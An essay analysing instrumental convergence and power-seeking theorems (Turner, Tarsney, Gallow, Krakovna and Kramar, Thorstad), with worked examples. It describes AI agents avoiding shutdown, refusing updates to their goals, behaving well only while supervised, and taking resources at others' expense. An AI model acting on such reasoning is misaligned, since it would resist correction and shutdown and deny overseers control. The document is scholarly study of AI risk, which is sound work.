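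*Turnpike Property and Convergence Rate for an Investment and Consumption Model* (2018) finds conditions under which the optimal portfolio of an investor who also consumes approaches its limit exponentially fast, but in one of the paper's numerical cases convergence is slow even over very long horizons. For agents in general, a goal about the state of the world at a distant date may stop affecting today's choices, while a goal about what happens every year may affect them however long the horizon.

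### How much the theorems take for granted

The investors in these theorems already want the same resource. Guasoni and colleagues assume that utility depends only on final wealth and strictly increases with it. The claim that agents with different goals all seek resources is therefore a premise of the portfolio theorem. The theorem's conclusion is that agents who seek a resource come to manage it alike.

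In a market one can sometimes derive the premise. Suppose an agent wants paperclips, which cost $p$ each, and assigns $n$ of them the utility $n^{1-R}/(1-R)$. Final wealth $W$ buys $W/p$ paperclips, so its utility is

$$p^{R-1}\,\frac{W^{1-R}}{1-R}.$$

The price enters only as a factor that multiplies every option alike, so it doesn't affect the choice. An agent that wants laboratory hours for curing a disease will hold the same portfolio at every horizon as one that wants paperclips, if they have the same $R$. Trading on the market therefore removes the difference between paperclips and cures before the turnpike theorem applies. The theorem applies to differences such as $c$, in how much an agent values different amounts of the same thing.

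This cancellation depends on steady prices. Suppose the price of paperclips rises and falls exactly with the risky asset, while the price of laboratory hours is constant. The agent that wants paperclips has a reason to hold more of the risky asset, because it protects against a rise in their price. Its best share in that asset is $m/(s^2R)+1-1/R$. With $R=2$ and the same numbers as before, that is 125%, against 75% for the agent that wants laboratory hours. Both agents want money, but their different goals lead them to hold different portfolios, and this difference doesn't shrink as the horizon grows, because the horizon doesn't appear in the formula.

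The theorem doesn't cover goals that concern more than the final result. For example, an investor who refuses to own shares in arms manufacturers cares about how wealth grows as well as how much there is at the end, and won't adopt a portfolio containing those shares however distant the horizon. Thorstad's refusal to rob a bank is the same kind of preference.

Growth matters as much as the common resource. Guasoni and colleagues assume that money in the safe asset eventually grows beyond any limit. If the interest rate is zero, $c$ stays the same as the horizon lengthens, and the investor with $R=2$ and $c=W$ holds 150% in the risky asset whether the horizon is one year or a thousand. If the rate is −1%, $c$ grows with the horizon, and the same investor holds 151% with one year left and 176% with 30. So $c$ can be irrelevant, marginal or relevant, depending on the economy. The theorems also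 assume that each investor can trade freely at market prices, so they don't cover agents that compete for a fixed stock of land or energy.

The requirement that more is always better excludes goals that a finite amount satisfies completely. For example, an investor who needs exactly $1 million in 30 years and has $412,000 now can put it all in the safe asset at 3% and has no reason to take any risk.

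These theorems don't cover Omohundro's other drives. Merton considers an investor who may die at any moment, and finds that the investor plans as if immortal but discounts the future at a rate equal to the yearly risk of death. But that risk is fixed, so the investor can't do anything to survive longer. The models also don't allow anyone to alter the investor's utility function or take control of the account. So we can't tell from them whether agents would protect themselves or their goals.

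The theorem about capital accumulation assumes less. One planner wants steel and the other wants grain, and both choose an even mix only because each good helps to produce the other and an even mix grows fastest. Different ends therefore lead to a common means, as the instrumental convergence thesis requires. But the theorem still assumes that both planners want a larger final stock, that the same technology produces everything either of them wants, and that growth has no side effects that either of them minds.

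## Do the power-seeking theorems show universality or only a majority?

The power-seeking theorems are a group of results about artificial agents. Unlike the turnpike theorems, they cover shutdown, and most of them don't assume that agents want a common resource. They conclude that, under most goals, an agent does better by staying on and keeping its options open. But most of them reach this conclusion by counting goals, and survival comes out ahead in the count because the goals differ in nearly every other respect.

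### Counting what an agent can still do

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses Markov decision processes, the kind of model in which the taxi drivers chose between town and airport. It leaves the reward function unspecified and examines what the environment alone implies about the best policies.

Suppose a robot stands at a fork. The left-hand passage ends at a switch that turns the robot off for good. The right-hand passage ends at three rooms, red, green and blue, and the robot can enter one of them but can't leave it again. A policy determines which states the robot visits and when. If the robot discounts rewards by a factor $\gamma$ at each step, a visit $t$ steps from now counts as $\gamma^t$. Adding up these weighted visits gives the discounted visit distribution

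$$\mathbf f^{\pi,s}=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathrm E[\mathbf e_{s_t}],$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $s$ is the starting state, and $\mathbf e_{s_t}$ is a list with a 1 for the state visited at step $t$ and a 0 for every other state. At $\gamma=0.9$, a robot that heads for the red room gives a weight of 1 to the fork, 0.9 to the passage and 8.1 to the room. The value of the policy is the sum of these weights, each multiplied by the reward of its state. A robot in the left-hand passage has one visit distribution available, and a robot in the right-hand passage has three.

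Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the average value an agent could attain from it, with two adjustments:

$$\text{POWER}(s)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathrm E\big[V^*_R(s)-R(s)\big].$$

Here $V^*_R(s)$ is the value of the best policy for the reward function $R$, and the average is over a distribution of reward functions. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent can't change the state it is already in, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as $\gamma$ approaches 1. If every reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, the left-hand passage has a power of 0.5, the average of one such number, and the right-hand passage has a power of 0.75, the average of the largest of three.

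These figures depend on the chosen distribution. If every reward function in it gave its only reward for being switched off, the left-hand passage would have more power. Turner and colleagues therefore use the environment's symmetry to make a statement that doesn't single out one distribution. Swapping the labels of the two passages, and those of the switched-off state and the red room, turns the only visit distribution on the left into one of the three on the right. In their terms, the right-hand set of options contains a copy of the left-hand set.

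The same swap works on reward functions. If a reward function makes the left-hand passage best, exchanging its rewards in the same way produces one that makes the right-hand passage best, and two different reward functions never produce the same one. So in every orbit (the set of reward functions obtained by reassigning the same values among the states), at least as many members favour the right as favour the left. Turner and colleagues mean this when they write that "most" reward functions favour the larger set. This definition allows an even split, but they rule that out when the larger set also contains something extra that could be uniquely best for some reward function.

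### A majority made of disagreement

If only the four final states carry rewards and these are all different, the count comes out as it did for the two doors with one object and three objects behind them. Being switched off gets the highest reward in six of the 24 assignments, or 25%. With $n$ rooms it is best in a share

$$\frac{1}{n+1}$$

of cases, which is 1% for 99 rooms.

As with the doors, a larger majority doesn't make the goals any more alike. Each final state is best under the same share of assignments, so two robots with independently chosen assignments end in different states with probability $n/(n+1)$. That is also the share of assignments that avoid shutdown, so in this example the majority for staying on and the chance that two robots end in different states rise together as $n$ grows.

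Another result, for agents that maximize their average reward over unlimited time, shows that the count depends little on anything special about shutdown. It implies that for any single state in which an agent could stay forever, provided there are other such states, most goals lead the agent to end up somewhere else. Turner and colleagues apply it to a robot that idles at one particular spot in the middle of a room. Most goals lead the robot to settle elsewhere, though it may pass through the spot. Shutdown differs only because the robot can't leave it, so most goals give the robot a reason not to enter it at all.

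Turner and colleagues infer from this that such agents would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could, but only conjecture that the agents would also accumulate resources in ways that harm others. Thorstad replies that keeping options open may not require this. He points out, citing work by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, that disempowering people could close off options, because it leaves fewer agents to interact with.

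Most goals can also favour the less powerful position. Turner and colleagues construct an environment that works roughly as follows. An agent can settle in any of three places. A road north leads to the first place, and a path from there joins a more direct road to the other two. With random rewards between 0 and 1 and almost no discounting, going north leads to a power of 0.75, against 0.67 for the direct road. But going north is best only for the third of goals that favour the first place, because it is a detour to the other two.

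### Rules that need not be optimal

Real agents seldom find the best policy. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) therefore replaces optimal choice with any decision rule that takes a parameter, such as a reward function. A rule is retargetable from outcome A to outcome B if rearranging the parameter turns every choice of A into a choice of B. Suppose $n$ different rearrangements do this and never produce the same parameter twice. Each parameter that leads to A then has $n$ counterparts of its own that lead to B, so in every orbit at least $n$ times as many parameters lead to B as to A.

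Their first example is the video game Pac-Man, with three possible outcomes: a ghost kills the player, or the player reaches a cherry or an apple. If these outcomes are assigned utilities of 10, 5 and 0, death is best in two of the six possible assignments. But the theorem also covers a rule that ignores utilities and picks an outcome at random, and a rule that takes a number from 1 to 6 and walks into the ghost only if the number is 1. The second rule keeps the player alive in five of its six settings, although it has no goals. The majority therefore doesn't depend on any feature that goals share.

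Turner and Tadepalli also suggest how capability might matter. In the adventure game Montezuma's Revenge, they consider a player rewarded for whatever is on the screen after 1,000 steps. Far more screens are possible beyond the first room than inside it. If there are 500 times as many, at least 500 times as many reward functions lead an optimal player to leave the room as to stay. But DQN, an early learning algorithm, explores too poorly to leave under any of the rewards they consider for it, which give a fixed amount for each item collected. Go-Explore, a later algorithm that explores much better, can probably learn to leave under many of them. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more impressive algorithms are generally easier to retarget and so show stronger tendencies of this kind.

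This would make capability a quantity whose growth increases the majority. The instrumental convergence thesis otherwise has no such quantity. But a more capable player leaves the first room more often because it can reach more places, and players with different rewards then go to different places, so their behavior becomes more varied as capability grows.

Another of their conjectures does involve a shrinking effect, that of a planning algorithm's initial guesses. The algorithm may start from random guesses about the value of each state and improve them step by step. Turner and Tadepalli expect the effect of these guesses to disappear if the algorithm runs long enough, so that the finished plan shows the same tendencies as an optimal one. The effect of a terminal reward on the first decision disappears in the same way in Shapiro's turnpike theorem. But the initial guesses are part of the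 algorithm, not the agent's goal.

### Resources spread over regions

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares proved a theorem in 2016 that deals with resources directly. Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* describes the theorem's setting as an environment divided into regions. An agent allocates resources among the regions, and fixed rules determine how each region changes and how many resources the agent has at the next step.

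A simple world of this kind has four regions, each with one unit of resources that an agent can extract and spend anywhere. Four agents each care about a different region and nothing else. An agent that uses only its own region's resources has one unit to spend there, but if it also strips the other three regions, it has four. Taking resources therefore benefits all four agents, not just a majority.

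They also agree for two other reasons. First, the resources are equally useful in every region, so they play the role that money played for the investors. Second, no agent cares what happens to the regions it strips. An agent that cared about two regions would have to weigh the gain in one against the damage to the other, and its choice would depend on how much it valued each.

### Three strengths of convergence

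Tarsney tries to avoid such specific assumptions. His agents care only about final outcomes, and he describes an agent's position by the set of lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes) it can bring about. He draws each agent's utility function at random from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike, excludes no range of utilities, and gives zero probability to indifference between all outcomes.

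A ranking of positions is weakly convergent if a random agent, offered two positions, is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked one as the lower. It is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the higher, and absolutely convergent if it does so with probability 1. The table gives the strongest of these grades that Tarsney proves for each of four ways of having more power. "With room to spare" means that, from any lottery in the weaker position, the agent could still shift a little probability between any two outcomes.

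| The stronger position offers | Grade |
|---|---|
| Everything the weaker one offers, and more | Strict |
| Everything the weaker one offers, with room to spare | Absolute |
| A relabelled copy of what the weaker one offers, and more | Weak |
| A relabelled copy, with room to spare | Strict |

Survival usually meets the condition in the first row, because a destroyed agent has only one lottery left and a surviving agent can normally get that same lottery by doing nothing. Turner and colleagues' copies correspond most closely to the third row. Only the second row gives near-unanimity, and Tarsney grants that real choices rarely if ever meet its condition, because most actions close off something.

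He also proves that no ranking of all possible positions can be even weakly convergent, because agents may want different kinds of control. Suppose there are four outcomes. One position lets an agent exclude any one outcome, after which the other three are equally likely. Another lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, with 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that hates one outcome and is content with the rest gets an expected utility of 1 in the first position and 5/6 in the second. An agent that loves one outcome and cares for nothing else gets 1/3 in the first and 1/2 in the second. Which position a random agent prefers therefore depends on whether most agents are easy or hard to please, and treating all outcomes alike doesn't determine that.

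The forecast improves when an agent has a chance of absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. If we scale each agent's utilities from 0 for its worst outcome to 1 for its best, absolute power is worth exactly 1 to every agent. A position that lets an agent bring about any outcome it chooses with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ is worth at least $1-\varepsilon$ to it. Two agents with opposite goals therefore value this position within $\varepsilon$ of each other, and the difference shrinks to zero as their power becomes absolute.

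This is agreement in the limit sense, but only about the value of a position. Once they have the power, the two agents will use it for opposite ends. Their goals also affect whether they try to get it. Suppose a failed attempt leads to an agent's worst outcome. An agent whose present prospects are worth 0.2 should try if its chance of success is above about 20%, but one whose prospects are worth 0.95 needs a chance above 95%. Tarsney makes similar exceptions for agents that already have good prospects and for cases where seeking power has serious downsides. He expects the result to predict little in a world with many powerful actors, where nobody can hope for near-absolute power.

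Power in this sense also doesn't always come at someone else's expense. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who would all accept any topping that one of them proposed, so each has absolute power over the pizza. He expects one agent's power to come at least partly at others' expense when agents want different things and won't give way, but he leaves the conditions for that to future work.

### Dreamland

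Thorstad, who focuses on the theorem of Turner and colleagues, changes the environment to reverse the count. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a network of states that an agent can move among but never leave, and where it does something harmless such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has 97 states and the alternative is still three rooms, the highest reward falls in Dreamland in 97% of assignments, so most goals favour going there.

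The theorem's defenders have two options here, and Thorstad sees a problem with both. If they accept the result, then an easy remedy for agents that resist shutdown is to build a Dreamland and teach them about it. If they reply that a sophisticated agent would see that one sheep-counting state is much like another, they are no longer arguing by counting states, so they can't infer much from shutdown being a single state.

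The second option is better. Developers train AI systems mostly on tasks in the outside world, so the systems' goals presumably distinguish many outcomes there and few among the sheep. This is a good reason to expect more goals to favour the rooms, but it is a claim about what training produces and would support the same forecast in an environment without any symmetry.

A universality reading has a further problem with Dreamland, because the count over an orbit depends on details that shouldn't matter if the result were universal. Blöte and colleagues gave each spin in the Ising model a third possible value and found the same critical exponents. But suppose an engineer describes the switched-off robot by 97 states instead of one, distinguished by the contents of a log file that nobody will read. The share of assignments that favour being off rises from 25% to 97%, although the robot and its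 surroundings are the same as before.

Montezuma's Revenge is another example, where the action that most reward assignments favour depends on what the rewards attach to. Suppose the player has five possible first actions and will die unless it starts by climbing down a ladder. If rewards attach to first actions, four fifths of the assignments favour one of the other actions, and the player dies. If rewards attach to where the player ends up, most assignments favour climbing down, because the player can reach more places that way. Turner and Tadepalli regard agents that people can retarget towards different outcomes as more useful and more worrying. That is reasonable, since people generally want AI systems for their results, but this reason is not part of the theorem.

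### Goals an agent could easily have had

Thorstad's other objection to the count applies even if everyone agrees on the list of states. An agent acts on the values it has, so we learn little about it from knowing whether it would prefer to avoid shutdown under most reassignments of those values. This would matter if the agent could easily have ended up with the reassigned values. He illustrates the objection with a choice between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. He values the two outcomes at 1 and −100, and it isn't plausible that he could easily have valued them the other way round. Adding blackmail and murder as options greatly increases the number of reassignments under which he would prefer a crime, but hardly changes the chance that he will commit one.

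Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this, noting that their use of "most" gives every member of an orbit equal weight, although some members may be more likely than others. Designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but may still find it hard to specify one that doesn't encourage power-seeking.

A short calculation shows how much the weights matter. Suppose there are 99 rooms and an off switch, and that training makes a goal that favours the switch $w$ times as likely as a goal that favours any particular room. The share of agents that accept shutdown is then

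$$\frac{w}{w+99}.$$

This is 1% for $w=1$, 50% for $w=99$ and 99% for $w=9{,}801$. If each piece of feedback doubles $w$, fourteen pieces turn a 99% majority against shutdown into a majority of more than 99% for it. Even a very large majority can therefore disappear quickly if training has any effect on the choice.

However, training may have no bearing on what an agent's goal rewards in a new situation. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) bases a theorem on this. It separates the states the agent visited in training from those it didn't. A goal is compatible with training if it makes the agent's trained behaviour optimal in every visited state. In the paper's model, the rewards of unvisited states don't affect this, so swapping those rewards gives another compatible goal.

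The agent then reaches a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. Shutting down yields the final state's reward once, whereas carrying on can yield a state's reward each time the agent returns to it. If shutdown is best for some compatible goal, swapping the final state's reward with that of a state whose discounted number of visits can exceed 1 makes carrying on best. With $n$ such states, carrying on is best for at least $n/(n+1)$ of the compatible goals for which the two choices are not equally good.

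The guarantee grows with the horizon. If an agent needs $j$ steps to reach a state and can then stay there, the discounted number of visits is

$$\frac{\gamma^{\,j-1}}{1-\gamma}.$$

Suppose that three such states are 10 steps away and 96 are 50 steps away. At a discount factor of 0.9, the formula gives 3.9 for the nearer states and 0.06 for the others, so only three count and the guaranteed majority is 75%. At 0.95, it gives 12.6 and 1.6, so all 99 count and the guaranteed majority is 99%. A longer horizon thus increases the majority, but it does so by adding states to the count, each of which suits a different goal.

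Krakovna and Kramar explicitly assume, among other things, that the agent learns a goal, that it cannot return to any state it visited in training, and that the training process selects the agent's goal at random from those compatible with training. The random selection is the hardest assumption to accept, and their own example counts against it.

In the video game CoinRun, researchers trained an agent on levels that always had a coin at the far end. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end of the level. Both "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fit the training, but so does every goal that agrees with them on the training levels and assigns arbitrary rewards in new ones. An agent with one of these goals, picked at random, would probably have headed for some arbitrary spot. The actual agent applied a simple rule from training to the new levels, which suggests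 that training strongly favours some compatible goals over others.

The example doesn't prove Thorstad right either, since the agent carried over the wrong rule. He regards such cases as typical of simple systems and expects such errors to become rarer as systems become more capable and train in more varied environments. Counting compatible goals will overstate the danger if he is right, but understate it if training reliably favours goals that conflict with shutdown.

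*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) defends the second possibility without counting goals. It argues that a system with misaligned goals would behave well as long as it expected its supervisors to penalize bad behaviour. Behaving well would earn high rewards, which would strengthen the goals that led to it. The argument assumes that the system already has such goals and understands its supervisors, but it is the right kind of reply to Thorstad because it describes how training could make some goals more likely than others.

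Tarsney remarks that the exact probabilities are partly beside the point, since a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent will seek power would be more than enough to worry about. That is a fair point about risk, but a universality claim must also explain why agents outside the majority would come to act like those in it.

### What a majority could add to a universality argument

A majority result can't support a universality claim by itself, because its proof doesn't show that differences between goals shrink. It could still be useful alongside a proof that they do, since it would measure how many goals lie in the same basin of attraction.

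Turner and colleagues provide part of such a proof. If an agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, the power of the two states differs by at most $1-\gamma$ times the range of possible rewards. The same limit applies to the difference between the two states' values under any single goal, when those values are multiplied by $1-\gamma$ to measure average reward.

Suppose that the robot can walk from any of the 99 rooms to any other in one step, and that rewards lie between 0 and 1. At $\gamma=0.99$, starting in the wrong room lowers the robot's average reward by at most 0.01, whatever its goal, and this bound shrinks to zero as $\gamma$ approaches 1. The switch corresponds to the shaft in the building with two laboratories, so the goals again fall into two classes, depending on whether being off has the highest reward. By the count, 99% of assignments are in the class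 where the robot avoids the switch.

In this argument, differences between goals shrink where the robot can undo its choice, but the majority for staying on arises at the switch, where it can't. A universality argument about real agents would have to show that the world beyond the switch is open enough for differences between goals to shrink, and how fast they shrink. It would also have to estimate how often training produces goals of each class, instead of counting assignments.

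## Which differences between goals keep their effect?

In physics, the relevant parameters are the ones that coarse-graining magnifies. A comparable test for agents is whether the best actions for two goals become more similar as the time horizon lengthens. Two lasting differences, already discussed, are whether being switched off is the best outcome under a goal and how averse to risk the goal makes the agent. Goals can also differ in how patient they make the agent, how much is enough to satisfy them, which means they allow, how obedient they make the agent, and how much they make it care about other people's power.

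### Patience

Suppose an agent can spend one unit of resources now or invest it and get two units after ten steps. With a discount factor of $\gamma$ per step, investing pays only if

$$2\gamma^{10}>1,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \gamma>2^{-1/10}\approx0.933.$$

An agent with a discount factor of 0.94 therefore invests, and one with 0.93 spends the unit at once.

If the agents can reinvest, a longer horizon drives them further apart. After 20 rounds of investment, the original unit is worth $(2\gamma^{10})^{20}$ units today, which is 4.4 for the first agent and 0.52 for the second. We can also write this as a renormalization step by setting $\gamma=e^{-\rho}$, where $\rho$ measures impatience, and treating every two steps as one longer step. Both $\rho$ and the growth rate of the investment then double, so the difference between them also doubles, as a relevant parameter would grow. The sign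 of that difference determines whether the agent saves, and it stays the same however many times we group the steps.

The sharp switch assumes that the agent values every unit equally. If each additional unit matters less (logarithmic utility), the agent does best by spending a fraction $1-\gamma$ of its resources at every step, so one agent spends 6% and the other 7%. Their choices are now almost the same. But if unspent resources grow by 7.2% a step, which again doubles them in ten steps, the first agent has 4.4 times its original resources after 200 steps and the second has about half.

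The boundary also depends on how fast resources grow. It falls to 0.871 if they double in five steps and rises to 0.986 if doubling takes 50, so saving is the best choice for more goals when growth is fast.

### Goals that a finite amount satisfies

An agent that starts with one unit of resources, doubles its resources every ten steps, and needs exactly 1,000 units will save for about 100 steps and then stop. Until then it behaves like an agent that wants as much as possible. Someone who watched both agents for only 90 steps would conclude that their different goals don't affect their behavior, but the two diverge at around step 100.

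Satiable goals of this kind are central to an objection by Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*. He accepts that an agent has an instrumental reason to do whatever promotes its goals. On one common account, an action promotes a goal if it raises the probability of success, but this doesn't specify what to compare the action with. Comparing it with doing nothing, the obvious baseline, gives the wrong answer for a job applicant who will get the post only if he does nothing, because doing nothing can't be better than itself. Sharadin's solution is to compare two named actions, so that doing one rather than the other promotes a goal if it makes success more likely.

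The argument that nearly all agents have reason to gather extreme resources depends on whether the alternative is no resources or moderate resources. Agents are more likely to achieve nearly any goal with extreme resources than with none, but this is dangerous only if they often face that choice, and a guaranteed basic income for agents would remove it. A reason to gather extreme rather than moderate resources would be more alarming, but Sharadin argues that many goals don't provide one. Someone who wants a stick of gum from the corner shop right now is as likely to get it with $1 as with $1 million. Someone who wants to belong to the middle class would fail by becoming very rich.

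The best reply is that few goals are certain to be achieved. A person who wants gum every day for 50 years may face inflation, theft and closed shops, and a fortune helps with all of them. On Sharadin's test, anything that makes a goal more likely to be achieved promotes it, so even this modest goal gives the person some reason to prefer the fortune.

He acknowledges that such reasons may be very weak, and satiable goals differ from others in how strong these reasons are. Suppose an agent has a 99% chance of success with moderate resources and a 99.9% chance with a fortune, but no chance if it tries to get the fortune and fails. The attempt is worthwhile only if its risk of failure is below 0.9%. An agent that wants as much gum as possible, and could multiply its supply by a million, should accept any risk below 99.9999%. An agent with a satiable goal may still have reason to use the same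 means, but it should accept far less risk.

### Restrictions, obedience and other people's power

A goal can also penalize certain means. Suppose an agent cares about how many resources it has at the end. Permitted means give it $R$ units, where $R$ starts at one and doubles every ten steps. A forbidden means would give it $2R$ units, but the goal subtracts a penalty for using that means. The effect of a longer horizon depends on the form of the penalty.

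| The goal deducts | The agent uses the forbidden means if | Effect of a longer horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 units, once | $R>1{,}000$ | The restriction fails after about 100 steps |
| $k$ units for each extra unit gained | $k<1$ | None |
| More than any possible gain | Never | None |

Physicists would call the fixed deduction irrelevant and the proportional one marginal. Thorstad uses the term "rapid swamping" for cases where a goal outweighs the harm of disempowering humanity. The first row shows that this can happen merely because the agent plans further ahead.

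*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* notes that an agent might have an aversion of any strength to seeking power, so no means is certain to be convergent. But it suggests that someone who knows nothing about an agent's preferences should consider an attraction to power just as likely, so most goals might still favor power. This symmetry is plausible only under complete ignorance. If developers penalize power-seeking in training, and the penalties work at all, aversion becomes more likely than attraction.

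Obedience goals are hard to classify because two goals that a designer could describe as "obey people" can recommend opposite actions at a long horizon. An agent that earns one point for every instruction it obeys has a reason to avoid being shut down, because it would then receive no more instructions. A penalty of 1,000 points for ignoring an order to shut down is enough to make it shut down only if it expects to obey fewer than 1,000 further instructions. If the goal is to obey as large a share of instructions as possible, an agent with a perfect record keeps it by shutting down when told, though an agent with a poor record might stay on to improve it.

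An agent may also care about what others lose, giving each unit they lose a weight $w$ relative to a unit of its own. If resources grow equally fast whoever holds them, the agent benefits from taking a unit when $w$ is below 1, whatever its horizon. If the agent's resources double every ten steps and other people's don't grow, that threshold rises to 2 at a horizon of ten steps and 1,024 at 100. A concern for others that is strong enough to restrain an agent planning a week ahead might therefore be too weak if it plans a decade ahead.

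### Desires drawn at random

These examples show how particular features of a goal matter. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, asks what remains of the convergence thesis if we know nothing about an agent's desires. He calls his agent Sia and represents her desires by a function that assigns a number to every possible world, meaning every way things could turn out for all she knows. He then treats the function as random, under three conditions:

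1. The expected number is the same for every world.
2. The number for a world is as likely to exceed this expectation by a given amount as to fall short of it by that amount.
3. The numbers for different worlds are independent.

Sia chooses the act with the highest expected value. Gallow counts a means as convergent, in a weak sense, if Sia is more likely than chance to choose it, which for $n$ options means a probability above $1/n$.

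If Sia makes a single choice between any two options with different expected consequences, she is equally likely to choose either. With $n \geq 3$ options, the probabilities can differ, but Gallow proves that each is at least $1/2^{\,n-1}$. For three options, this means each has a probability between 25% and 50%. The proof assumes that a world includes the choice Sia makes, so no two acts can lead to the same world.

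He does find three biases. The first, for which he also assumes that the numbers follow a normal distribution, is towards acts that leave less to chance. If act $A$ leads to world $i$ with probability $p_i$, the spread of its possible expected values is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\sum_i p_i^2}.$$

The spread is 1 for a certain result and 0.71 for a coin toss between two worlds. A wider spread makes an act more likely to be the best or the worst. If Sia chooses between one certain result and two such coin tosses, she picks the certain result 37% of the time and each coin toss 32% of the time.

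The second bias is towards acts that allow more choices later. Suppose there are ten prizes, and each day Sia can either take that day's prize and end the game or wait for the next. If she cares only about which prize she gets, the first is her favourite in a tenth of cases, and she waits in the rest. The third bias is towards keeping her present desires.

Gallow finds no such bias for survival, cognitive enhancement, technology or resources, which make up the rest of Bostrom's list. Enhancement may even leave more to chance, because Sia doesn't know what she will choose afterwards. If her only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, gathering resources only delays her. A bias towards more choices isn't a bias towards survival either. In Gallow's example, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if she survives, face the same choice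 again. Most of her possible plans begin with playing, so if she is equally likely to adopt any of them, she will probably play.

The first of two replies is that his second bias covers much of what the thesis claims about technology and resources, because they often allow more choices. Suppose an agent can make one product by hand, or build a workshop and then make any one of nine other products. Random desires are equally likely to favour either of any two finished plans, but 90% of them favour a plan that starts with the workshop. Gallow can accept this as a claim about that environment, since he denies only that such means are favoured in general.

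The second reply concerns independence, and I think it is the stronger one.

In the roulette example, being alive after two games and being alive after three are different worlds with unrelated values. But an agent that doesn't care how many games it has played has no reason to play even once, unless it would rather be dead. An agent that wants paperclips assigns similar values to any two worlds with the same number of paperclips, however it made them. Gallow treats the agent's choice as part of the world because an agent that calculates digits of $\pi$ might prefer not to interrupt its work to seize resources. But an interruption already reduces the number of digits calculated, so it doesn't need a separate value.

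In an online discussion of a draft of the paper, Gallow replied that he had chosen the most natural distribution he could find, and asked critics which one they would use instead. The question is fair because, if the values of worlds are related, the result depends on how, and orthogonality doesn't determine that. His agents are also an extreme case for a universality claim, since each world's value is a separate parameter and a longer horizon gives no reason to expect any of these parameters to lose its effect.

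### Keeping a goal

Gallow's third bias supports Bostrom's claim that agents will protect their goals. Suppose Sia can keep her desires and then choose between $a$ and $b$, or adopt new desires that would certainly lead her to choose $a$. If she keeps her desires, she can choose the better of two worlds, but only one world is available if she changes them. If the values of all three worlds come from the same distribution, she keeps her desires two times out of three. Gallow expects the same mechanism to operate in many other decisions, but not all.

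Southan, Ward and Semler, in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. An agent is instrumentally irrational if it has a goal and fails to take the necessary means. An agent that abandons its goal no longer has it, so it doesn't fail in this way. One objection is that an agent that thinks murder is wrong has a reason not to become a murderer. According to a defence of the paper on the forum LessWrong, the paper rules this out because the objection relies on moral realism, the view that there are moral facts, and the instrumental convergence thesis doesn't assume moral realism.

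The strongest reply to the timing objection is that an agent usually has to decide before its goal changes. Suppose an AI system that wants paperclips can install an update tonight that will make it want staples from tomorrow. Tonight it still wants paperclips and expects fewer if it installs the update, so it will refuse if it maximizes expected utility. The objection is more convincing for changes that nobody chooses. An agent whose goal fades has made no mistake, and it may have been unable to prevent the change.

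The reply also assumes that the goal is about the state of the world, regardless of who brings that state about. Suppose an update would make an agent want something easy to get. An agent that wants there to be paperclips should refuse the update, but an agent that wants to satisfy whatever desires it has tomorrow should accept it. A longer horizon doesn't remove this difference, because the further ahead the first agent looks, the more paperclips it would lose by accepting.

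### Does convergence need tuning?

An agent will keep gathering resources at others' expense over a long horizon if it is patient enough, no reachable amount satisfies it, its gains outgrow any restrictions, it has no overriding wish to obey an order to stop, and it gives little weight to what others lose. Each condition is a threshold, so a small change to a goal usually leaves it in the same class. Convergence therefore doesn't need tuning, unlike a critical point, which requires an exact temperature.

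But all five conditions have to hold for the same goal. If they were independent, all five would hold for 59% of goals if each held for 90%, and for 17% if each held for 70%. Nobody has measured these shares, and training is likely to make the conditions depend on one another.

Developers who want AI systems to finish long projects have a reason to train them to be patient. But most tasks have an end, which favours satiable goals, and developers also train for obedience and restraint. Thorstad gives a small example of restraint. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would consider giving every living person tumours to speed up its research, it refused, saying that its goal would be to end suffering and save lives. The answer shows that the model could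 recognize an unstated restriction, but it is weak evidence that an agent would respect one during a long task when breaking it would help.

Competition could favour patient agents even if training doesn't. If the agents that spend 6% of their resources at each step start with only 1% of all resources, and those that spend 7% start with the rest, the patient agents hold 99.8% after 1,000 steps. No agent's goal has changed, and the impatient agents may be as numerous as before. This result requires that agents keep what they earn and that nobody stops them. An operator who shuts down every system that hoards resources would select for impatient agents instead.

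### Secure cooperation and retaliation

The environment can change which means are common even when every goal stays the same. If an agent needs 1,000 units after 100 steps and thieves take 1% of its stock at each step, it has to start with 2,732 units. Theft therefore gives even an agent with a satiable goal a reason to gather more than it will use. Protecting the store removes that reason, because 1,000 units are then enough.

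Rivals who can retaliate have a different effect. Suppose two agents with different goals share a supply of energy under an agreement that gives each of them 3 units a step. An agent that breaks the agreement gets 5 units in that step, but from then on its rival retaliates and leaves it with $r$ units a step. If units are equally useful at every step, keeping the agreement is better when

$$\frac{3}{1-\gamma}>5+\frac{\gamma r}{1-\gamma},\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \gamma>\frac{2}{5-r}.$$

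With $r=1$, every agent whose discount factor is above 0.5 keeps the agreement. Patience favours cooperation here, whereas it favoured accumulation in the first example. If the rival can't retaliate at all, an agent that breaks the agreement gets 5 units at every step, so agents will break it however patient they are.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* notes that when there are many powerful actors, seeking power can also rule out attractive options, such as a quiet private life. Gallow adds that people's response to an attack would be hard to predict, so the bias against leaving things to chance that he describes might count against attacking them.

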